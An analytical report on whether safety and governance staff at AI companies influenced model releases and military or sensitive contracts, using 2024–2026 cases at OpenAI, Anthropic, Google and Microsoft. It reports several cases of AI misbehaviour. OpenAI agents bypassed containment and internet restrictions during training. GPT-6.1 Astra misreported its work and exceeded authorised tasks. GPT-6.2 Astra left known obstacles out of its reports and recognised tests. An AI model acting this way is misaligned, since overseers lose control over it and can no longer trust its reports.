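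In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. This was the outcome the policy executive and the advisers had wanted, and it came about two months after one of them was dismissed.

The objectors were probably not the only cause of this result. Investors reportedly had doubts as well, and OpenAI was cutting side projects, including Sora, which it closed in the same month. The age-estimation fault was also a practical obstacle, since a launch that exposed many children to erotica would have brought lawsuits and quite possibly new laws. The objectors most plausibly helped to delay the launch until these other pressures had built up. Delay is an underrated form of influence, because a product that misses two launch dates is easy to cut when money or attention is short.

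OpenAI began introducing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, and Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist there, announced in *The New York Times* that she was resigning over them. She argued that users had entrusted the chatbot with an "archive of human candor" and compared OpenAI's direction to Facebook's (Tech Brew, 2026). OpenAI said that it would label adverts and that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig feared that the income would eventually push the company to break those promises.

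It is unclear what Hitzig told her managers before the rollout, so her case is weak evidence about whether they listened. But the contrast with adult mode fits Widder and colleagues' finding that engineers' concerns were harder to resolve the closer they came to the organisation's main goals. OpenAI could drop erotica without damaging its finances, while adverts were a way to pay for a service that most people use without a subscription.

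### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not make it generally available. The model was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to around 40 others that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

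Risk-evaluation staff clearly played a part in this. The Frontier Red Team published much of the technical evidence that the model was dangerous, and without it Anthropic would have found a restricted release hard to justify to customers. Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour review of an early version's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Though brief, the review gave alignment researchers a fixed opportunity to object while the model was still inside the company.

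According to Anthropic's system card, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, so credit for the decision does not go mainly to whoever wrote the policy. It is unclear whether someone persuaded the leadership to restrict the release or the leadership decided on its own after reading the test results. It is also unclear whether the Frontier Red Team recommended a limited release or only reported its findings.

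Other motives were present too. A very large model is expensive to run, and a company short of chips may prefer a few dozen customers to millions. The announcement also brought Anthropic a great deal of attention and close relationships with some of the biggest buyers of AI. KDnuggets had described a similar suspicion about GPT-2 seven years earlier. Anthropic was heading towards a sale of shares, which makes the suspicion stronger here, but outside organisations could use Mythos Preview and check whether the flaws it found were real, which makes it weaker.

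### OpenAI's pauses and the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, both times after its AI agents had gained access to outside systems or bypassed controls meant to contain them. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning, which trains a model before release by rewarding good results on practice tasks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

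The second pause came in late September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to an agent that bypassed internet restrictions during training on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, so the pause went well beyond training. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had resumed by mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access.

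Publicity alone is a poor explanation for these pauses, because training competes for scarce chips and every lost week helps a rival. But it is unclear which staff proposed either pause. Executives might have acted without anyone's advice, since an agent breaking out of its restrictions is such an obvious reason to stop. Security staff would have wanted to fix the flaw, and lawyers to limit liability. Safety researchers who had been warning about this kind of event may have found executives unusually willing to listen, but an outsider can't tell whether executives were responding to those researchers or to the event itself.

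The details of OpenAI's response might show more about how much influence its researchers had. Cutting the models' internet access makes some kinds of training harder, and somebody had to judge that this was necessary and sufficient. If researchers had recommended the same measure before September and been overruled, the incident changed the decision. If they designed it afterwards, they influenced how OpenAI resumed training rather than whether it stopped.

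The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra show a clearer link between staff work and the outcome. After testers confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refused advanced cyber requests. The restriction closely matched the finding, and OpenAI did not weaken the model in unrelated areas such as law or chemistry.

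After the attack on Hugging Face, and with regulators paying attention, OpenAI would probably have restricted Astra somewhat even without a formal finding. But the finding triggered a written requirement for safeguards at that level, and ignoring it would have been hard to defend publicly. The risk-evaluation staff affected the terms of the launch, but there is no sign that they delayed it by much. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, two days after confirming that the model met the threshold.

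### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tended to go beyond the task the tester had authorised without checking first.

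Saachi Jain said there was always a trade-off and that the company set a particularly high bar for models it released to users. Executives don't usually ask the head of safety to defend a decision that the safety staff opposed, so her staff probably recommended shelving the model, though nobody has confirmed this.

The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI. Its annual developer conference opened the next day, and Jackson noted that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He expected people to accuse OpenAI of seeking publicity but found the accusation unconvincing, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of danger. OpenAI was raising money and considering a share sale, so it had no obvious reason to frighten them.

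Two other motives are harder to dismiss. First, OpenAI was under close scrutiny. Around the same time, it joined five other large companies in promising the White House that they would police themselves, and another incident just after a release would have been extremely damaging. Second, customers were going to give GPT-6.1 Astra long tasks with little supervision, and an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work is a bad product even for someone with no interest in AI safety. Product managers could have reached the same conclusion from the same test results.

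This may be why the testers succeeded. In the interviews by Ali and colleagues, ethics staff did best when they could present a concern as a way to improve the product. The findings on GPT-6.1 Astra did not need to be reframed that way. If the tests had instead shown a model that fully satisfied its users but was slightly more useful to criminals, Jain's staff would have found it harder to make their case, at least if the risk was below the framework's thresholds.

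GPT-6.1 Astra remains unreleased. OpenAI said in September that it would keep using the same underlying model for later versions, and in mid-November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model called Sol. Shelving GPT-6.1 therefore delayed the release of an improved Astra to customers by about a month. The useful question is whether GPT-6.2 Astra had the faults that kept GPT-6.1 from being released.

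OpenAI reported in its system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. A similar fault was one of the two reasons OpenAI had given for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said it was investigating the omissions but launched the models anyway. The fault may have become mild enough to accept, since leaving something out is less serious than giving a false account of it, or commercial pressure may have grown. Bloomberg noted that the launch came days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Without published scores for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tests, outsiders can't tell how much the new models improved on it.

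Test results are also becoming less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Zvi argued that tests grow more misleading over time, so a new model that only matches the previous one's scores has actually got worse. If he is right, risk-evaluation staff will find it harder to stop a launch, because their tests will make models look better behaved than they are.

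OpenAI set tighter default restrictions on cybersecurity help for GPT-6.2 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts against recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and the engine inside it, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI admitted that the restrictions would obstruct some legitimate security research, and the new models were less helpful than GPT-6 Astra even with permitted cybersecurity work. Companies rarely release a successor that is worse at something customers pay for, so the restrictions are good evidence that the test results influenced the decision. As in September, testers narrowed what the public could do with a model, but it still went on sale.

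GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach the High threshold for self-improvement, the ability to help make better AI systems. Before expanding its own use of the model in Codex, OpenAI assessed the model's behaviour, isolated its research systems more thoroughly and built a central monitor called Control Room that can stop a model's tasks. Internal use matters a great deal for the danger of self-improvement, because an AI system can help build its successor inside the company even if customers never receive it. Infobae does not identify the staff who asked for these measures.

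Google initially restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced two days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). It is unclear who wanted the restriction or why. Companies often release a new model to a few customers first for ordinary reasons, such as finding faults or rationing chips, so limited access alone is very weak evidence of caution.

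### David Robinson's account of launch culture

David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, publicly resigned a few days after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. His essay in The Atlantic on 3 October was titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

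Robinson wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. OpenAI has long presented this as a safety measure, because real use reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. Robinson thought it came from "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. That optimism is reasonable when a company can undo its mistakes, as OpenAI could with the update that made GPT-4o's responses flattering. He argued that it becomes dangerous with systems that might act on their own and escape control, because the first serious failure could be irreversible.

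He proposed that AI companies rely more on experts from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers build in enough redundancy that no single fault or human error leads to disaster. He also argued that before building much more capable models, the industry needs new science to ensure that they behave safely when nobody is watching. He had helped write OpenAI's rules, but The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported his view that new rules and laws would not be enough. His position resembles the second kind of decoupling, in which people follow a procedure and the product comes out much the same.

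OpenAI replied that it did not let its models advance beyond what it could safely manage and secure, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It also cited more work with outside evaluators and better monitoring that could catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

The reply is accurate about the pauses but doesn't fully answer the criticism. OpenAI paused training after its agents had already caused trouble, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after training it and finding the faults. In both cases the company discovered a problem and then responded to it, which is the method Robinson was attacking. He might reasonably answer that a nuclear operator has to show that a reactor is safe before switching it on. OpenAI might answer that nobody yet knows how to show this for an AI model, and that tests are meant to catch faults before release. They disagree over whether a company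 should keep building more capable models when nobody knows how to show that they are safe.

Robinson is a good witness on haste because he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, so he would have seen when test results arrived and how much time remained to act on them. He had also worked on more launches than most testers, which makes it less likely that he was generalising from one bad experience. His testimony is weaker evidence about influence on decisions. Press accounts of his essay describe a culture but don't identify a launch that went ahead over his objection. His job was to explain to the public what OpenAI had tested and decided, so he may not have been present for the most important arguments.

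According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. Speed can weaken a team without anyone overruling it. Busy staff finish launch reports, which have deadlines, and postpone arguing about whether the company should launch so often, and by the time they are free, the next launch is approaching.

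### Which staff the decisions can be traced to

The evidence of influence is strongest for risk-evaluation staff. Their findings preceded the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, and in each case the company did roughly what the findings implied. The decision on adult mode is the only one that can be traced even partly to governance staff, and the company had several other motives for it. No release decision in this section can be traced to a societal-impact team. Hitzig's objection to adverts raised the sort of question such a team studies, but OpenAI introduced them anyway.

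Part of this gap may come from what companies publish. System cards report test results in detail, so outsiders can match a tester's finding to a decision. No company publishes a policy officer's private warning that a product will harm teenagers, and the one at OpenAI became public only through a leak. Governance staff may therefore have stopped other products without outsiders knowing. But the gap is too wide for disclosure alone to explain, because only the testers have thresholds to invoke.

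The table applies the three tests to each case. A dash means the answer is unclear or the test does not apply because the decision went against the advice.

| Case | Who took a position | Stated beforehand? | Did the decision move towards it? | Do other motives fall short as an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk-evaluation staff** | | | | |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Preparedness team | Yes, that time was short | Partly: a fallback plan and money, but no delay | Probably, for the fallback plan |
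| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers | Yes, as an impression | No; OpenAI withdrew the update after users complained | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Frontier Red Team | Findings yes, recommendation unclear | Yes | No: cost and publicity |
| GPT-6 Astra cyber restrictions, September 2026 | Testers under the Preparedness Framework | Yes | Yes, on access; the launch went ahead | Partly: the rule required safeguards, but recent attacks also favoured them |
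| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Safety Systems | Findings yes, recommendation unclear | Yes | Partly: the cost was high, but the model was also a flawed product |
| GPT-6.2 Astra cyber restrictions, November 2026 | Testers under the Preparedness Framework | Yes | Yes, on access; the launch went ahead | Partly, as for GPT-6 Astra |
| **Governance staff and outside advisers** | | | | |
| Adult mode, 2025 to 2026 | Head of product policy; council on well-being | Yes | Yes, after the policy head's dismissal | No: investors, legal risk and a narrower product range |
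| **Staff outside these teams, or unidentified** | | | | |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Unidentified OpenAI staff | Yes, reportedly | No | — |
| Grok 4 on Azure, August 2025 | — | — | — | No: reputation |
| Adverts in ChatGPT, early 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, research scientist | — | No | — |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | — | — | — | No: security and legal risk |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | — | — | — | — |

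## Reviews of customers, contracts and sensitive uses

Governance staff had little traceable effect on recent release decisions, but some of them run separate sensitive-use reviews, in which they check whether the company should sell or permit a particular application of AI. The same model can sort a hospital's letters or help police pick out faces in a crowd, and tests before launch can't show how a customer will use it.

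### How Microsoft reviews a sensitive use

At Microsoft the procedure starts with an employee on a product or sales team. That employee must notify the Office of Responsible AI if foreseeable use or misuse of a system meets any of three criteria, listed with examples in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*:

- The system could have serious consequences for someone's legal status or opportunities in life, for example by deciding who gets healthcare first.
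- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a workplace safety alarm might if it failed.
- It could restrict people's human rights, as image-recognition cameras in public places might if they deterred people from assembling.

The office also defines a list of restricted uses, which carry specific limits on development or deployment, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a disclosure under an international code of conduct.

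The office's Sensitive Uses team reviews each case with the engineers, or with the staff building a product for a particular customer. Microsoft has said it also calls in a wider panel of researchers, engineers and lawyers for cases without precedent. Reviewers can ask for extra safeguards or a narrower product. For example, Reuters reported in 2021 that Microsoft's reviewers had approved software that imitates a person's voice only on condition that the company checked the speaker's consent and vetted purchases.

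It is unclear whether a team that dislikes the result can formally appeal. A dispute would most naturally go to the Responsible AI Council, which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead. Its members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including sales. The council holds oversight meetings quarterly, so an urgent deal would probably go directly to Smith or Scott. Reviewers therefore have a short route to senior leadership, but those leaders are also responsible for the company's revenue.

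Between July 2025 and June 2026, the team received more than 450 cases, nearly a quarter of the more than 1,900 it has received since 2019. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar software that acts with some autonomy. About 135 cases, or nearly 30%, were custom products for particular customers, including roughly 28 in healthcare and 13 in financial services. Staff also submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features to a separate review before release.

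Microsoft breaks down the sensitive cases by technology and industry but not by result, so outsiders can't tell how many projects reviewers refused, if any. The company's wording suggests that refusals are uncommon. It describes the reviewers' work as guidance, and its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* called it "hands-on counseling". A case study that Microsoft chose to publish describes how a team got through the review and launched a feature that gives AI products a memory of past conversations.

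A refusal rate would still need context. Suppose the team had refused 22 of the 450 cases, about 5%, and each was a trial worth $100,000. Microsoft would have given up $2.2 million, a trivial sum for a company its size. The same 22 refusals would mean much more if one of them were a national government's main cloud contract. An informative report would give the number of cases refused, the number that reviewers substantially changed, the number that sponsors dropped after a first conversation, and the approximate amount of money involved.

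### Google's reviews and the credit-scoring refusal

Google based its review process on the AI principles it published in June 2018. That December, Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, described three levels of review. A responsible innovation team made the first assessment, senior specialists advised on technical questions, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases and those that affected several products. Google had completed more than 100 reviews by then. It has since reorganised its responsibility staff, so it is unclear how much of this structure survives. The company now says it assesses hundreds of public-sector projects a year, according to CNews' *Google отказалась от создания системы голосового управления роем БПЛА по заказу Пентагона* (2026), but this figure doesn't show how many it refuses on ethical grounds.

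Google's cloud business had its own committees to review customer deals. In 2020 a financial firm wanted Google to help build a system for deciding whom to lend to. Reuters later reported that one committee, known internally as Lemonaid, voted unanimously against it. The system would have learned from past lending, so the committee feared it would repeat past discrimination by race and sex. The committee had rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, and it now barred all deals involving creditworthiness until the company could resolve the problem.

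This is the clearest case of a review determining a company's decision. The committee acted before the sale, and Google followed its decision. No one campaigned publicly against the project, which outsiders learned of a year later. Lawyers might have advised against it anyway, since many countries prohibit discrimination in lending, but legal advice alone would more likely have led to conditions than to a ban on the whole category. The committee's leader and her counterpart in sales both wanted a general ruling. Sales staff may prefer a clear prohibition to months of work on a deal that reviewers then reject.

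### Three restrictions at Microsoft

Brad Smith said in April 2019 that Microsoft had refused to sell facial recognition to a Californian law-enforcement agency. The agency wanted to use car and body cameras to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped and compare it with a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that the system would lead officers to hold innocent women and members of ethnic minorities more often, because developers had trained such software mostly on pictures of white men. Microsoft later said, in an account of its sensitive-use programme, that it had declined to build and deploy specific applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

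Internal review probably decided this case, since the request wasn't public and Microsoft could have accepted it quietly. The review relied on outside research. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had shown that commercial software, including Microsoft's, misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft did gain from announcing the refusal, because it was asking for facial recognition laws at the time and could present itself as a responsible seller. It also said it had sold the technology to an American prison. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, Microsoft went further and promised not to sell facial recognition to any US police department until there was a national law. Amazon and IBM had announced restrictions days earlier, so outside pressure explains that promise better than a review does.

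In June 2022 Microsoft withdrew the features of its Face service that were meant to infer people's emotions from their expressions. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using them. Natasha Crampton, who leads the Office of Responsible AI, cited the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are and the difficulty of inferring them across different populations. Microsoft made the change alongside a new version of the internal standard that her office maintains, and no recent scandal had forced it to act. But psychologists and campaigners had been making the same case for years, and staff turned it into a decision, probably helped by the feature being a minor product.

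In the third case, Microsoft acted mainly because of outside reporting. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of a very large number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. In September Smith told employees that the inquiry had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for the unit. Microsoft kept its other business with Israel's defence ministry.

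Microsoft had said only months earlier that an inquiry had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. Employees had protested for more than a year, and the company had dismissed several of them. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's reporting had helped. Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance of civilians gave it grounds to act, but its reviewers either hadn't known how this customer was using the service or hadn't managed to stop it.

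### From Project Maven to the end of Google's weapons pledge

Google's dispute over military work began with Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to use AI to analyse drone footage. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* recounts that roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it in 2018 and several resigned. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees then, so nearly one in twenty had signed. In June 2018, Google announced it would not renew the contract. It had told staff that Maven was worth about $9 million, but leaked emails showed that colleagues expected it to eventually be worth as much as $250 million a year.

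Google's AI principles followed within days and listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. A mass protest had therefore produced the rules that a small governance team would later apply. In October 2018 Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. The contract was going to a single winner, which most people expected to be Amazon, so withdrawing was easier for Google than giving up a sale would have been.

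The rules were less effective in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have provided cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that people at Google had warned before the signing that Israel could use the services in ways linked to human-rights violations, including in the West Bank. According to The Intercept, Google's consultants recommended keeping its AI tools from the Israeli military. Google signed the contract even though the advice was early and specific.

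In a letter, about 200 DeepMind employees, 5% of the division, asked leaders to stop military customers from using DeepMind's technology and to set up a body to prevent future military use. After the press reported the letter, Google maintained that the Nimbus contract was not directed at "highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Four employees said that they had received no meaningful answer to the letter, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. Earlier that year, Google had dismissed dozens of other staff over protests against Nimbus.

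On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of prohibited applications from its principles. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. Google now promises to proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, with human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

This changed what a reviewer has to prove. Under the 2018 text, a reviewer could block a project, at least on paper, by showing that it was a weapon, and the sponsor had to explain why it wasn't. Under the current text, the reviewer also has to persuade colleagues that the harm outweighs the benefit, which a sales team will describe in terms of national security and revenue. Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. He may have meant that Google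 still weighs harms carefully, but it no longer rules out weapons in advance.

### The drone contest and the classified agreement

Google's reviewers could still stop some military work under the new principles. On 25 January 2026, Google submitted a proposal to a Pentagon contest for software that would turn spoken commands into instructions for a swarm of drones. It withdrew on 11 February, as 김 reported in *구글, 미 국방부 드론 기술 개발 경쟁 프로그램서 자진 철회*, citing Bloomberg. Later stages of the contest were to include sharing information about targets and running the drones from "launch to termination".

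BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that Google withdrew from a drone-swarm competition worth up to $100 million after getting through the first round. Google's official reason was a shortage of resources, but internal records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. CNews adds that staff recorded the official reason only after the withdrawal, and that Google did not answer Bloomberg's questions about the review. It also reports that some employees on the project were disappointed, which, along with Google's success in the first round, makes a real shortage of engineers seem less likely. The public knows about the review only through a leak, and the evidence that it stopped Google from pursuing a lucrative military project is good but incomplete.

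By then Google was also negotiating a much broader agreement to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, tried to stop the agreement or at least add binding limits. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he recalls that senior managers kept telling him not to worry, saying that leadership shared his concerns and wouldn't agree to "all lawful use". He answered with a memo predicting that leadership would agree to it, citing Google's government business, its exposure to antitrust cases and its weakened principles.

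Turner organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, which about 250 staff signed. He also spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal for a review body to advise on contracts. To make the proposal acceptable to the business, he gave Google Cloud two of the body's seven seats and limited any delay to ten days. Executives could overrule the body, but would have to disclose this to AI staff in a yearly report. On 1 April he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates, who were enthusiastic but said he wouldn't get an answer for months. He asked the senior staff again and received no reply.

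Turner's campaign may have unintentionally made the Pentagon hesitate briefly about working with Google, even though employees couldn't change the company's policy. Dean and other Google staff signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The New York Times reported in March that the brief had added to some officials' worries that Google might withdraw under staff pressure, as it had in 2018.

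In late April more than 600 employees asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse all classified work, arguing that Google could not otherwise guarantee it would avoid involvement in serious harms. Within days, the press reported that the company had signed an agreement to do such work. The 600 were about 0.3% of Google's nearly 195,000 employees, a far smaller share than in 2018, but they included senior DeepMind engineers who would be hard to replace. On 1 May, the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

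The contract states that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the employees' two main fears, but also that Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, as Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports. Turner considers the wording on surveillance and weapons non-binding and weaker than OpenAI's. Google said it remained committed to the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also told Business Insider that it had been receptive to Turner's ideas.

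Turner is partisan, but he gives dates and names, and the signing confirmed his prediction. His account is strong evidence that management's private assurances were unreliable. It is weaker evidence about Google's formal review, because he was a technical researcher who took up the issue on his own initiative. The reviewers may have objected and been overruled, approved the agreement under the looser principles, or seen it too late to affect it. Turner also acknowledges one senior person who worked hard to stop the deal, but he doesn't describe that person's role.

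### Resignations over military work

Turner left in June, as did René Mayrhofer, a principal engineer on Android's security. TechSpot reported Mayrhofer's departure in *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships*. In May DeepMind staff in Britain had voted to unionise over military contracts, according to Fortune, and in June the world's largest sovereign wealth fund backed a push for more oversight of how governments use Google's AI and cloud services. Dean had left by early August. He had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but Turner notes that no public information ties Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

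In October two more DeepMind researchers resigned and explained why to the BBC. Andreas Kirsch thought Google's governance was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified settings, and that current models weren't robust enough for them. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked there for three years, said her main reason was Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She spoke despite restrictions in her employment contract, according to Financial Express. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* quotes an internal letter in which she urged colleagues to "stay human".

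Google replied that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, including compliance with its AI principles and acceptable-use rules. It said that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns and that its policies forbid retaliation. But Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* reported that some current and former staff told the BBC that speaking publicly about military work could damage their careers.

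The reply describes a review procedure, but the researchers who resigned were mostly objecting to what happens after the review. Once a model is on a military network with no internet connection, Google has little means of checking whether the customer keeps to the contract's terms, so Kirsch's complaint would stand even if every review had been careful and honest.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon later asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced the designation and issued the formal determination four days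 later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

Amodei defended the limits personally, and nothing public suggests that a review committee imposed them on him. Governance staff probably wrote the contract language, since they write the company's usage policy, but it is unclear whether they proposed the limits or turned his views into clauses. The limits also don't rule out all military work. Anthropic unsuccessfully entered the same drone contest that Google left, and 김 reports that the company judged its proposal consistent with Amodei's red lines, so someone there did check a specific project against the limits.

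The limits cost Anthropic its Pentagon contract, and the Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems. Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors had to stop using Claude altogether, which would have threatened sales far larger than the contract. He later narrowed this to a ban on using Claude in their Pentagon work, and other federal agencies may still buy from Anthropic. But Turner thinks the original claim had already frightened customers. Publicity is therefore a poor explanation for the refusal, even if the refusal improved the company's reputation among researchers.

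Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, ruling that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one but delayed the effect of its ruling, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

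The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. It reasoned that because the company builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company might alter the model to block work the department considered authorised. The legal question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On this reasoning, a safeguard can be a security risk because the supplier controls it.

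On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion first and found reasons later. They also warned that developers would stop adopting safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panels that sided with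 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Whatever the court decides, governance staff at other companies now have a harder time arguing for limits in military contracts. Before 2026, asking for a limit risked only that sale, but a sales executive can now object that the customer may retaliate against the rest of the business.

### Whether reviews bind small contracts more than large ones

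A company might let its reviewers reject small deals, which makes the review look effective at little cost, while senior leaders make the decisions on large deals. The table lists the cases that can test whether this happens. A dash marks an undisclosed value.

| Case | Value | Purpose | What the company did | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, credit scoring, 2020 | — | Specific | Refused | Internal review |
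| Microsoft, police cameras, by 2019 | — | Specific | Refused | Internal review, using outside research |
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About $9 million at first | Specific | Did not renew | Staff protest |
| Google, Pentagon cloud bid, 2018 | $10 billion | General | Withdrew | Principles, missing certifications, poor chance of winning |
| Google, Project Nimbus, 2021 | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | General | Signed despite warnings | — |
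| Google, drone contest, 2026 | Up to $100 million | Specific | Withdrew | Apparently internal review |
| Google, classified agreement, 2026 | $200 million | General | Signed despite protest | — |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | — | General, until the press exposed a specific use | Cut off some services | Press reports |
| Anthropic, Pentagon, 2026 | $200 million | General, with two limits | Kept the limits and lost the contract | Chief executive |

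The suspicion has some support. Google signed Nimbus against advice, and the credit-scoring and police deals that companies refused were probably small. But contract value alone explains the other cases poorly. Google withdrew from the competition for the biggest contract in the table, though it might well have lost anyway. The classified agreement was worth only about twice the drone prize, and Google made opposite decisions about the two within three months.

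The purpose of the contract fits the pattern better. Google and Microsoft turned down or left all four projects with a specific purpose. Reviewers could say exactly what was wrong with a drone swarm or a lending system and compare it with a written rule. A general contract gives them much less to object to, because the customer chooses the uses after signing. Turner argues that under an agreement for any lawful use, nobody will warn Google's ethics reviewers that Gemini is about to help select a target.

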